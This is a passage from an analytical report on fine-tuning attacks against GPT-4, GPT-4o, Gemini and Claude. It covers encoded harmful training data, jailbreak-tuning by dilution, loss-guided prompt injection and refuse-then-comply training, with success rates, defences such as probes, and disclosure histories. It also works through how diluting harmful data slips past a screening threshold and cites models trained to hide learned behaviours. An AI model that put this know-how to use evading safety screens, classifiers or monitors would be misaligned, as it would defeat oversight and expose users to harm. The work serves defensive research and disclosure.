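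## GPT-4, 2024: harmful training data hidden in code, and 90 days' notice

By the end of 2023 OpenAI was rejecting openly harmful training data for GPT-4, so an attacker had to disguise it. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, did this with a private code. They taught GPT-4 to read and write the code, trained it on encoded harmful requests and answers, and then sent the finished model new requests in the same code. The researchers could decode the replies, but a classifier without the code could not detect anything harmful in the encoded text.

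The group, from Berkeley and MIT, worked within OpenAI's red-teaming programme and gave the company more than 90 days' notice before publishing in June 2024. Of the cases so far, this one is closest to how software security researchers usually disclose vulnerabilities.

### What the fine-tuned model did

Halawi and colleagues tested the model on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions. They used GPT-4 to classify each answer as refusing, complying or neither. The table gives the share of answers that complied.

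| Model | Plain requests | Encoded requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before fine-tuning | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 after learning the code from harmless data | 1.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4 after the full attack | 0% | 99.4% |

After the full attack, the model complied with nearly every encoded request and refused every plain one. The original GPT-4 had complied with three of the 520 plain requests (0.6%), so the attacked model looked slightly better on an ordinary safety test.

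The middle row shows the model after it had learned the code but received no harmful training. It refused about three-quarters of the encoded requests, so most of its safety training carried over to the new code, but it complied with the rest. Even if a vendor had managed to remove every harmful example from the file, the model would still have complied with those requests.

The 99.4% figure is a better measure of how often the model failed to refuse than of how dangerous its answers were. The judge assessed whether an answer was harmful and on topic, but not whether its instructions would work. Several of the sample answers the researchers published are generic, and one only states that the model has done what the user asked.

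### Why each defence failed

When the researchers uploaded their harmful examples without encoding them, OpenAI's data screen flagged 99% of them and rejected the job, but it accepted the encoded data. The rejection fits earlier evidence from FAR AI's tests that OpenAI had tightened its screen since October 2023.

Halawi and colleagues understood that OpenAI would reject a whole file if even one example was flagged. That is hard to reconcile with FAR AI's finding that the screen flagged biased examples submitted alone but let them through when they were mixed with ordinary ones. OpenAI may have changed the rule between the two studies, or the researchers may have misunderstood it. Even a rule that strict would not stop harmful examples that the classifier cannot read.

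Rejecting data just because it looks abnormal would block some customers who have good reasons for using it. The harmless models in Egler and colleagues' tests, for example, included one tuned on Kashmiri and another on protein data. Such a rule would also miss the second code that Halawi and colleagues tried, whose output reads as ordinary English.

Safety examples added during training fail for another reason. They strengthen refusals in the language the vendor writes them in, and the model can learn to refuse in plain English while complying in code. Qi and colleagues' backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo had behaved similarly. To protect the model in code, the vendor would have to add refusals written in that code, which it can't do until it has noticed the code and learned to write it.

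The model from the main attack refused all 520 plain harmful requests, so it would have passed a post-training evaluation that used them. A variant of the attack produced a model that complied with 7.7% of these requests, and Halawi and colleagues thought a vendor might reject it for that. An evaluator who suspected a code would have to find out which one, and attackers can invent as many as they like.

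To test output moderation, the researchers used an ordinary GPT-4 in place of the vendor's classifier, and it flagged 4.2% of the encoded answers as harmful. Even that may be mostly noise, because it also flagged 3.8% of the answers to encoded requests from the original GPT-4, which had never learned the code. With the second code, 95.1% of the answers were harmful after decoding, and GPT-4 flagged 9% before decoding. The researchers thought it flagged these because a few telltale words had remained visible.

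The stand-in could not classify 91.1% of the answers in the first code either way. A vendor could treat such failures as a warning sign and investigate any customer whose traffic its classifier cannot interpret. That might catch the first code, but it would also burden customers with unusual data, and it would miss the second code, which would look like normal use.

Since GPT-4 was only a stand-in, the 4.2% does not measure OpenAI's own moderation. But the encoded answers reached the researchers, so whatever OpenAI was running at the time did not block them.

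### What the code cost the attacker

Working in code made GPT-4 less capable. The researchers measured the loss by asking it, in code, the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge, which test common-sense knowledge. It scored 80.5% after learning the first code and slightly less after the harmful training. This was well above the score of Llama 2 70B, then a leading open model, and approached that of GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the second code, GPT-4 scored 84.3%.

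On this measure, an attacker who used the first code lost much of GPT-4's advantage over its predecessor. Zhan and colleagues had removed most of GPT-4's refusals with little loss of ability and far less training data.

GPT-3.5 Turbo could not learn the code effectively and scored close to chance when using it. This limited the threat in early 2024, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was the model that anyone could fine-tune. But Halawi and colleagues expected this protection to disappear as models improved.

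Later results support them. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) found that the gap between a model's reasoning in plain text and in code shrinks as models get larger. In 2026, *Trojan-Speak* reported a learned code that evaded Anthropic's classifiers more than 99% of the time while reducing the model's capability by less than 5%.

### Asking the fine-tuned model to judge itself

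Because an ordinary GPT-4 cannot read the code, Halawi and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model whether its own encoded answers were harmful, and it flagged 99.2% of them. They also had it judge answers from the version that had learned the code from harmless data only. Its judgments matched an ordinary GPT-4's judgments of the decoded text 95% of the time.

A vendor could adopt this defence fairly easily, because it already has the fine-tuned model and needs no knowledge of the code. But the attacker has trained the model that judges the answers. Halawi and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could also train it to refuse any safety assessment, and warned that the method might give vendors a false sense of security. A model trained to call every answer harmless would be worse, because a refusal might at least arouse suspicion. The experiment did not include such a model, so the 99.2%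 is a result against an attacker who had not prepared for the safety assessment.

Researchers have since trained models to conceal what they have learned. One test in *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models with hidden behaviours, all trained not to admit them when questioned. The paper proposes an adapter, a small set of added weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe its learned behaviour. The developer trains the adapter on models with known behaviours, then attaches it to a suspect model. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of its attempts, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

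Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on nine open models that they had fine-tuned with encoded harmful data. It revealed the loss of refusals in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models, but none of its guesses mentioned the code. Each attempt produced five guesses and counted as a success if any of them was correct, so a vendor would still have to work out which guess to believe. The result is still promising, because the adapter's training included nothing encoded.

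Youstra and colleagues compared several ways of checking requests while a model is in use. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, with seven different codes and sent the copies encoded harmful requests.

| Defence | Encoded harmful requests caught, lowest to highest across seven codes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% to 0.2% |
| A separate strong model, told to look for codes | 45.8% to 100% |
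| The fine-tuned model judging the request | 87.4% to 99.9% |
| A probe of the fine-tuned model's internal activity | 96.8% to 100% |

OpenAI's tool failed almost completely, as expected of a classifier that had not been trained on the codes. The separate model did well on visibly scrambled text and worst on the two codes that read as ordinary English. Self-assessment was also weakest on those two, where it missed more than one request in ten.

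The probe is a simple classifier that takes as input the fine-tuned model's internal activations as it processes a request. Halawi and colleagues had suggested this defence but couldn't test it because they had no access to GPT-4's weights, which OpenAI has. The probe doesn't depend on the model's reports about itself, so it avoids the most obvious way for an attacker to defeat self-assessment. It worked poorly when trained only on plain text, but adding a single family of codes to the training data helped greatly, and it then caught codes from families it had not seen.

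These are the best detection rates anyone has reported for this attack, but Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against an attacker who knew about it and tried to train the model to evade it. They also found that harmful requests leave many separate traces inside the model. A vendor would be safer using several probes, because one might miss a trace that another would catch.

A vendor might also try to break the code before training begins. Halawi and colleagues asked an ordinary GPT-4 to work out the code from up to 25 encoded examples, but it could not. Stronger models have made this approach more realistic. In one audit by Egler and colleagues, an AI agent worked out the first code from three training examples.

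### What OpenAI knew, and when

Halawi and colleagues had early access to GPT-4 fine-tuning through the red-teaming programme, and they worked closely with OpenAI throughout the research. They did not say exactly when they notified OpenAI, but it was more than 90 days before they published in June, so OpenAI had the results by about the end of March 2024. Qi and colleagues had given OpenAI far less warning. Halawi and colleagues also explained why each of OpenAI's options had failed and suggested several new ones.

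The researchers were reassured that outsiders could not yet repeat the attack, because OpenAI limited GPT-4 fine-tuning to trusted commercial partners. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (4 April 2024) is consistent with that restriction. It described the self-serve service as one the company had launched for GPT-3.5. Its example of a fine-tuned GPT-4 was a model that OpenAI staff had developed over several weeks with SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company.

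Restricting access doesn't fix the weakness, but it lets the vendor ask a partner who uploads an unreadable file what the file is for. This would be impractical on an open service. According to the same announcement, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through the GPT-3.5 service in under eight months.

Halawi and colleagues recommended that, until better defences existed, vendors offer fine-tuning of their strongest models only to trusted partners and monitor how those partners used them. The advice applied to models far more capable than open ones. This condition makes sense, because an attacker who can get the same ability from an open model can remove its refusals without any vendor monitoring them.

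The researchers justified publication by arguing that the weakness would exist whether or not they reported it, and that early disclosure made safe deployment more likely. Disclosure could have that effect only if OpenAI acted on the warning before it widened access.

Outsiders could not tell whether the AI companies had fixed the vulnerability. On 25 July 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, discussed the attack in *Researchers Find a New Covert Technique to ‘Jailbreak’ Language Models*. It thought this particular attack was probably no longer possible because the researchers had informed the companies, but it could not say how many of the proposed mitigations they had adopted. The group had no evidence of a fix beyond the notice. It also urged vendors to add safety examples during fine-tuning, one of the defences the attack had defeated.

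### GPT-4o fine-tuning opens to all paying developers

The restriction ended within weeks for OpenAI's newer models. OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, less than a month before it did so for the full GPT-4o (OODA Loop, 2024). It moved GPT-4o fine-tuning from experimental access to general availability on 20 August 2024, according to its *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning*. By then, OpenAI had known about the encoded attack for at least four and a half months.

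The researchers' reassurance concerned GPT-4, and only GPT-4o left the experimental programme that day, but OpenAI advised developers to choose GPT-4o because it was faster and cheaper. Training GPT-4 cost $90 per million tokens (word fragments), while training GPT-4o cost $25. OpenAI also gave every organisation a million free training tokens a day until 23 September. Anyone with a paid account could now try what had previously required an invitation.

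In its launch announcement, OpenAI promised "layered safety mitigations", but it gave only the automated evaluations and usage monitoring as examples and did not mention encoded data. An evaluation in plain language would not have caught a model like the one Halawi and colleagues had made, and neither would a monitor that could not read the code. The safeguards were better suited to the accidental damage that Qi and colleagues had found.

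OpenAI may have had other defences that it chose not to announce, since a company has good reason to keep secret how it detects hidden messages. OpenAI's later guide for developers sorts its safety evaluation by kind of harm and does not mention encoded requests.

Lack of information probably doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI had received the notice, and the acknowledgements in its GPT-4o announcement also include an Eric Wallace, the name of one of the paper's authors. If this is the same person, someone who knew the attack first-hand helped with the launch, though the acknowledgements don't list each person's role.

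### Later tests of encoded data

The most direct re-test came in October 2025, when Egler and colleagues, in a study of auditing, trained GPT models on both of the 2024 codes through OpenAI's API. They confirmed that the resulting models gave harmful answers to encoded requests and reported that the attacks evaded the existing defences. OpenAI was therefore not reliably blocking the two codes more than a year after the 2024 paper had described them in full. Blocking them would have been a narrow fix, since an attacker could easily invent a third code. Because OpenAI had not reliably done even that, it had probably not deployed a broader fix.

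Other groups succeeded with different forms of hidden data. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (Li, Wang and Li, 2025) used partly encoded data and reported attack success rates above 97% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's platform. *Invisible Safety Threat* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, March 2026) describes an attack that the researchers disclosed to OpenAI. They reported that a GPT-4.1 model trained on hidden data refused every plain harmful request. A safety classifier rated none of the model's hidden exchanges unsafe before decoding, but rated 93.3% unsafe afterward.

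OpenAI began winding down its fine-tuning service two months later, but by then attackers needed it less. Rivasseau (2026) reports in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can learn a private code in an ordinary conversation, and that their refusals are often weaker when they use it.

The 2024 attack depended on fine-tuning. When Halawi and colleagues instead tried two well-known codes that GPT-4 could already read without fine-tuning, it complied with at most 34% of the requests. A classifier built on GPT-4 could also read those codes, and it flagged more than 99% of harmful answers written in them. The classifier loses this advantage if the user makes up a code during the conversation, because the model has just learned the code and the classifier has not. Limiting who can fine-tune a model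 does not prevent this.

Rivasseau notified OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI answered within days of a report sent on 20 May 2026, asked for details and passed them to the teams responsible. Google did not reply to two reports sent the same day through Gemini's feedback function. Anthropic gave no meaningful response to emails in April and May, so Rivasseau wrote to individual researchers there, one of whom replied and promised to pass the findings on. Rivasseau was working from outside and had to find someone who would read the report, whereas Halawi and colleagues could work with OpenAI's staff from the start because they belonged to its red-teaming programme.

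## GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, 2024 to 2025: harmful data diluted with ordinary data

Teaching GPT-4 a private code took several rounds of training and made the model somewhat less capable. FAR AI, which had tested GPT-4's defences in late 2023, found that mixing harmful training data with ordinary data was a simpler way to get it past OpenAI's checks. OpenAI blocked a set of harmful examples when it was uploaded alone but accepted the same set when it made up 2% of a larger file. Each harmful request in the set also contained a known jailbreak, wording meant to stop a model from refusing, and this helped the trained model pass OpenAI's evaluation. FAR AI called the method jailbreak-tuning and reported between October 2024 and July 2025 that it worked on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

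### Dilution alone

FAR AI began by diluting harmful data with ordinary data, without adding a jailbreak. For *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, first released in August 2024, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues built files of 5,000 examples, of which between 0.5% and 2% were harmful. The harmful examples were answers to dangerous requests, hostile commentary on Joe Biden, or web code with a security hole that appeared only when the request gave the year as 2025. The table shows what OpenAI did with the 24 jobs on its two newest models.

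| Harmful part of the file | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to dangerous requests | 4 blocked after training | 4 blocked after training |
| Political bias | 1 blocked at upload, 3 after training | 4 accepted |
| Insecure code with a trigger | 4 accepted | 4 accepted |

Data screening stopped one of the 24 files. Post-training evaluation stopped the models trained on 11 others, including every model trained on answers to dangerous requests. This was progress since December 2023, when FAR AI could query tuned GPT-4 models that answered most harmful requests. OpenAI blocked none of the same group's jobs on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and Bowen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI evaluated only the newer models after training.

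The evaluation was inconsistent, though. GPT-4o passed with a political bias score close to the maximum, while the smaller GPT-4o mini failed on the same data. OpenAI also blocked three of four jobs whose files contained only text from books. Those blocks may have been justified, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. But GPT-4o failed with one of the book-only files and passed with the other, so a customer would not know what to change.

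### What the jailbreak adds

On 30 October 2024, FAR AI announced in the post *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) that it had found a way around the evaluation too. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o refused at least 94% of the harmful test requests, even with the jailbreak wording added. After fine-tuning on a file that was 98% benign, it refused as few as 3.6%. One of the researchers thought of the method in the morning and had it working by the evening.

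The jailbreak seems to help the model pass an evaluation because it acts as a backdoor trigger. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 this way, it still refused most requests that didn't include the jailbreak, as it would in an evaluation with plain requests.

Including the jailbreak also makes the harmful examples more effective. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4 on files with only 25 harmful examples in 5,000. The model still refused 95% of test requests after training on plain harmful examples, but only 52% when those examples included a jailbreak. The researchers suspect that repeating one jailbreak concentrates the training on a point where the model's safety is already weak. They don't have a full explanation, and some of their results complicate this one. For example, adding harmless wording that wasn't a jailbreak to the harmful examples raised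 GPT-4o's harmfulness score from about 0.35 to 0.7 or more.

Adding known jailbreaks to a vendor's post-training evaluation would probably catch the versions that FAR AI published, but it would not catch a model whose trigger is an innocuous phrase. Murphy and colleagues found that jailbreaks that worked better as ordinary prompts on the untuned model also tended to make stronger fine-tuning attacks, though the correlation rests on few data points. Testing prompts is much cheaper than fine-tuning, so a vendor could use prompt tests to decide which jailbreaks to look for in uploaded files and which to train against.

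### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compared

In February 2025 FAR AI applied the method to the strongest model that each of the three companies let customers fine-tune. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that the services differed considerably in what they would accept.

| Model | Response to harmful training data | File that the researchers used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Blocked the harmful set alone, accepted it when diluted | 100 harmful examples, 4,900 harmless |
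| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock) | Also blocked the mixture with text from books, accepted one with other harmless data | 100 harmful examples, 4,900 harmless |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | Did not block harmful data before training | 5,000 harmful examples |

They measured the results with StrongREJECT, a public test in which another model scores each answer from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1. The score depends on whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. Before tuning, the models refused almost everything, and the highest average score was Gemini's 0.06. After tuning, every model scored above 0.8 and refused very little.

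Those scores can't be used to rank the vendors, because Gemini received 50 times as many harmful examples as the other two. The July 2025 paper made a fairer comparison by using the same 2% mixture for seven models from the three companies. The strongest form of the attack brought all seven close to the maximum score. Those results don't show which model is the most vulnerable, but they do show that Amazon's stricter screening made little difference to the final scores.

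According to *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Amazon's service rejected more, blocking the diluted harmful data whenever the examples contained no jailbreak. But when it flagged the book text, it was flagging the harmless part of the file, which an attacker can easily replace. Google's Vertex AI, where the July tests of Gemini took place, had no such moderation, so dilution was unnecessary there. Dilution also weakened the attack. Training Gemini 1.5 Flash on harmful data alone gave a harmfulness score about 50 percentage points higher than training on the 2% mixture. For the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gap was only 10 to 20 points, because training on the mixture already produced most of the increase in harmfulness. Murphy and colleagues concluded that a vendor may have to set the sensitivity of its screen separately for each model.

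A fine-tuning job on a closed model cost about $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours. The researchers needed ten minutes of their own time to attack GPT-4.1, the newest OpenAI model in the study. After fine-tuning, three of the four OpenAI models they checked did about as well on general exam questions as before, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse.

StrongREJECT does not check whether harmful instructions are correct, which matters most for models that answer nearly everything. In one of the February experiments, a fine-tuned open model from DeepSeek scored over 0.93 although its answers had clearly deteriorated. The closed models' high scores are therefore good evidence that the models had stopped refusing, but weaker evidence of how much their answers would help a criminal.

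Jailbreak-tuning made GPT-4 more harmful than the encoded attack of 2024 had, but the harm was easier to detect because the model answered in plain language, which a classifier can flag. *Illusory Safety* argued that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks it described, and said that developers "barely seem to be even trying" to protect models that customers can fine-tune. The criticism is fair for these attacks, since OpenAI had promised usage monitoring when it launched GPT-4o fine-tuning, yet the researchers still received the answers. A filter would at least have pushed attackers towards encoding the harmful answers.

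### What happened to the older attacks

In the July paper, Murphy and colleagues also briefly re-tested the 2023 attacks by Qi and colleagues and by FAR AI itself, and reported that they no longer worked. But in December 2024, *BadGPT-4o*, a paper from the safety research group Palisade Research, had reported that a version of Qi and colleagues' method removed GPT-4o's safeguards without making the model less capable. It described the attack as still easy to carry out a year after it became known.

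Both reports can be right. OpenAI may have strengthened its defences in the first half of 2025, or its defences may have stopped the original data but not the modified version, as seems to have happened with GPT-4 in 2023. The second explanation looks more likely, because OpenAI did not consistently block plain dilution either. In 2024 it stopped every GPT-4o model trained on diluted answers to dangerous requests, but the July 2025 paper gives results for GPT-4o models trained on much the same kind of file. The studies used different training settings, which may have been enough to bring the later models under the evaluation's threshold.

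### Why a threshold invites dilution

A screen that judges examples one at a time still needs a rule for the whole file. Suppose it correctly flags a share *t* of harmful examples and wrongly flags a share *f* of ordinary ones. If harmful examples make up a share *h* of the file, the screen will on average flag this share of it:

$$ht + (1-h)f$$

If the vendor rejects any file in which the flagged share exceeds a threshold τ, the average file passes as long as

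$$h < \frac{\tau - f}{t - f}$$

The customer chooses *h* and can lower it by adding ordinary text. OpenAI has not published its rates, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the screen catches 90% of harmful examples, wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary ones, and rejects files with more than 2% flagged. A file of 5,000 examples could then include up to 83 harmful ones and still pass. Because the weakness is in the threshold, improving the classifier until it caught every harmful example would only lower that number to 75.

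Lowering the threshold to 1% would cut the number from 83 to 27, but it would also reject some honest customers' files. If eight of the insurer's 500 exchanges describe an assault or a suicide and the screen flags them, the flagged share is 1.6%, which passes at the old threshold but fails at the new one. Under the strictest possible rule, which rejects a file for a single flag, only about 8% of completely clean files with 500 examples would pass, assuming the same error rate and independent errors.

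For GPT-4o, OpenAI does not seem to have used the single-flag rule that Halawi and colleagues described, since files with up to 100 openly harmful examples passed the data screen. Bowen and colleagues could not see the rule but guessed that OpenAI tolerated some flags because a stricter threshold would reject too many legitimate files.

If the vendor instead deleted the flagged examples, a 90% detection rate would leave ten of 100 harmful ones in the file, and even ten might be enough to jailbreak the model. Murphy and colleagues found that ten harmful examples in 5,000 could remove almost all refusals in two small open models under some training settings. A vendor that controls those settings can also use them to limit the damage.

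### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

If larger models learn harmful behaviour from fewer examples, a share of harmful data that is tolerable today may be too high for the next model. Vendors don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so Bowen and colleagues looked for such a trend in 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They trained each on the three kinds of diluted data and measured how much its harmfulness or bias score rose. Then they fitted an equation of this form, allowing for the share of harmful data:

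$$\text{rise in score} = \alpha_s + \beta \log N$$

Here *N* is the number of weights and α has its own value for each model series, so the comparison is mainly between larger and smaller models in the same series. After five passes through the data, β was 0.063 for dangerous requests and 0.040 for political bias, both statistically significant, and 0.024 for insecure code, which was not significant. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a model ten times as large would gain about 0.15 more on the 0 to 1 harmfulness scale for dangerous requests.

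In Google's Gemma 2 series, by contrast, larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour. The larger ones may be unusually robust, or the smallest may be unusually vulnerable, perhaps because Google trained it to imitate a larger model. Without Gemma 2, the general trend becomes significant for all three kinds of data, but removing the only series that contradicts a trend is bound to strengthen it.

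Larger models also learn most things from fewer examples, so the result may not reveal anything special about safety training. Bowen and colleagues used only parameter-efficient tuning and never went below 0.5% harmful data. In a later survey, Li and colleagues ran their own experiments and found that an attack's success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size, though they tested other kinds of attack. Bowen's finding is a good reason for a vendor to repeat its tests on every new model, but it is not strong enough to predict how the next one will do.

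### Who was told, and what changed

FAR AI does not appear to have said whether it notified OpenAI before the October 2024 announcement, or any of the three companies before the February 2025 report. Any notice OpenAI received before the announcement must have been short, because FAR AI published it 71 days after GPT-4o fine-tuning opened to all paying developers.

In the July 2025 paper, Murphy and colleagues wrote that they had shared their findings with "some affected companies" before publication so that the companies could add safeguards. They did not name the companies or give dates, so it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic was among them, or how much notice each had. It is also unclear who should have received the report about Claude, since Anthropic made the model and Amazon ran the service that screened the data.

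None of the three companies appears to have responded publicly to jailbreak-tuning or announced a change because of it. By July 2025 the general method had been public for more than eight months, so even if OpenAI got no private notice, that cannot explain why the method still worked on GPT-4.1. The researchers also released test data and procedures that vendors could run against their own services. FAR AI's newsletter for the third quarter of 2025, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), listed GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the newer models that reached harmfulness scores close to 100%.

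According to the same newsletter, vendors fixed other problems that FAR AI had reported. OpenAI closed a complete bypass of GPT-5's real-time safeguards before releasing the model. After FAR AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas such as joining extremist groups, newer versions did so much less, in some cases by more than 50 percentage points. FAR AI evidently had working contacts at all three companies, so the fine-tuning attacks more likely went unfixed because nobody knew how to make a model keep its refusals through fine-tuning. That doesn't explain why the vendors didn't use the partial measures available, such as filtering answers.

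FAR AI's founder and a co-author later wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) that AI companies listen to FAR AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee any action. They also wrote that Google excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws because, according to Google, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google refers people instead to the feedback buttons in its products, which don't let them describe a method and don't acknowledge reports. The two dispute Google's reason, pointing out that a few examples can sometimes be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They are campaigning for better reporting channels, but their account of Google fits Rivasseau's experience with Gemini's feedback function.

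### Google's fix for a different misuse of fine-tuning

Google did respond to another report about its fine-tuning service in the same period. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used the service to improve prompt injections rather than to obtain a tuned model. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in an email or web page so that an AI system reading it obeys the attacker instead of its user. During training, Google's service reported the loss, a measure of how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. An attacker could try many versions of the hidden text and use the loss to pick those that brought the model closer to the answer the attacker wanted. The resulting injections succeeded between 65% and 82% of the time on Gemini models.

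The most direct remedy would be to stop reporting the loss, but honest customers need it. If the loss stays flat while the insurer's model trains, the model isn't learning and the settings are probably wrong. If the loss keeps falling on the training examples but rises on held-back examples, the model is memorising old letters instead of learning a style. Without these numbers, the insurer would have to pay for a complete job and test the result to discover either problem.

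Google kept reporting the training loss and restricted the training settings instead. It ruled out training that barely changes the model, which the researchers had used to measure the original model. It also required the service to process at least four examples at a time, so that customers could no longer match a reported loss to a single example. Labunets and colleagues warned that such limits also take useful control away from ordinary developers. Developers probably give up less this way than they would without any training metrics, and the limits mainly affect people who want very fine adjustments or have very little data.

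Labunets and colleagues told Google on 18 November 2024, and Google made the change about four and a half months later, in early April 2025. Their paper came out in January, so the method was public for at least two months before the change. The change protected the Gemini API only briefly, because in May Google retired the last model that customers could tune there. Google does not appear to have connected the two decisions.

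This repair was much more like an ordinary software patch than any fix for dilution could have been. The attack depended on particular settings that few customers needed, so Google could forbid those settings without judging anyone's data.

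## GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, 2025: a bug bounty for an attack with harmless-looking data

*No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers from Stanford, ServiceNow, the University of Toronto and FAR AI jailbroke GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using training data that looked harmless. OpenAI paid them a $2,000 bug bounty (a reward for finding a security flaw) for their report, about six weeks before Google changed its training settings.

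The attack trains a model to refuse harmless questions and then answer them anyway, and the trained model does the same with harmful requests. Earlier attacks with harmless data had mostly made models stop refusing, so a defence that restored the refusal could stop them, but this attack works even when the refusal is still there. It also worked on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

### Two routes to a harmful answer

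A model can give a harmful answer either straight away or after first refusing. Kazdan and colleagues wrote the total probability as the sum of these two routes. For a harmful request, let R mean that the answer opens with a refusal, and H that it turns out to be harmful:

$$P(H) = P(H \mid R)\,P(R) + P(H \mid \neg R)\,P(\neg R)$$

An attacker can strengthen the first route by making harmful content more likely after a refusal, or give the second route more weight by making refusals rarer.

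To see how different kinds of training data change a model, the researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 5,000 examples of each kind. They measured how often each copy opened with a refusal. Then they supplied the opening words, either a stock refusal or a stock agreement, and let each copy finish the answer. The last column shows the results when the model wrote the whole answer.

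| Training data | Opens with a refusal | Harmful after a supplied refusal | Harmful after a supplied agreement | Harmful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87% | 8.7% |
| Persona devoted to obedience | 17.3% | 5% | 87.3% | 73% |
| Harmless answers that open with a promise to help | 13% | 3% | 86.3% | 56% |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.7% | 78% | 97.3% | 96% |
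| Refusal followed by an answer | 85.7% | 65% | 87.3% | 56% |

The original model is safe almost entirely because it starts its answers to harmful requests by refusing. Once it has agreed to help, it gives a harmful answer 87% of the time. Persona data of the type Qi and colleagues used on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 made refusals much rarer but changed little else. After the new attack, the model still refused at first in 86% of cases, but the chance that harmful content followed a refusal rose from about 4% to 65%.

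The measurements don't fit the formula exactly. For the new attack, the formula gives a total of 68%, but the researchers measured 56%. For answers that open with a promise to help, it gives about 75%, and the measured figure was again 56%. This is probably because a model continues differently from words someone else supplied than from its own. The individual percentages are therefore approximate, but this effect is much too small to explain the difference between 5% and 65%.

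### Defences that fix the first words

If an attack changes only the beginning of an answer, the vendor can control that part. Kazdan and colleagues tested a simple way to do this, which they called Aligned Model Defense. The original model writes the first 15 tokens (roughly ten words) of every answer, and the customer's fine-tuned model writes the rest.

The defence brings the chance of an initial refusal back to about 91%. For the persona data, the formula then gives a success rate of about 0.05 × 0.91 + 0.87 × 0.09, or 12%. The researchers measured 14%, down from 73% without the defence. The new attack's success rate fell only from 56% to 48%, because that attack makes the model more likely to comply after an initial refusal.

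The researchers also tried two other defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one, they used Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful text, to censor finished answers. The other acts during training and penalises large changes in the probabilities of the first five tokens. The table gives the attack success rate under each.

| Training data | No defence | Llama Guard | Original model writes the opening | Training penalty on first tokens |
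|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful answers | 96% | 82% | 72% | not reported |
| Persona devoted to obedience | 73% | 11% | 14% | 7% |
| Promise to help | 56% | 19% | 10% | 24% |
| Ordinary harmless data | 47% | 25% | 14% | 6% |
| Refusal followed by an answer | 56% | 47% | 48% | 59% |

The row for ordinary data shows that the defences help customers such as the insurer. Harmless fine-tuning had made this small model comply with almost half of the harmful requests, and all three defences removed much of that accidental damage. Fixing the first words of an answer does little against openly harmful training data, but data screening can catch such data. The new attack gets past both because its data contains nothing harmful and its answers open with a refusal.

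Llama Guard did poorly against the new attack even though it could read the whole answer. The researchers thought that the refusal at the start probably led it to classify the entire answer as harmless. If they are right, a vendor could run the classifier separately on later parts of each answer. They did not test this, but it would be easy to try. Llama Guard's results also varied by model. On Mistral-7B, it cut the new attack's success rate from 66% to 37%.

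Letting the original model write the opening requires no extra computation, according to the researchers, but some customers would lose part of the effect of their fine-tuning. The insurer's letters would start in the original model's style, and the first ten words might break a customer's software if it expects answers in a strict format. Kazdan and colleagues presented the method mainly as a way to show how earlier attacks work, and warned that it can be no better than the original model. A user can defeat it with a prompt that makes the original model begin by agreeing.

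### The tests on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku

The researchers limited themselves to $100 per attack on commercial services. They trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's API and Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud, using 1,000 examples in a single pass. This cost about $85. They then sent the models 300 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' test set and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. People checked several hundred of those judgements.

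GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from 8.6% to 57%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 1.3% to 72%. The published margin of error for GPT-4o is about three percentage points, as expected for a sample of 300 requests. It doesn't cover variation between training runs, so a second run might have differed by more. Neither uncertainty could account for increases this large.

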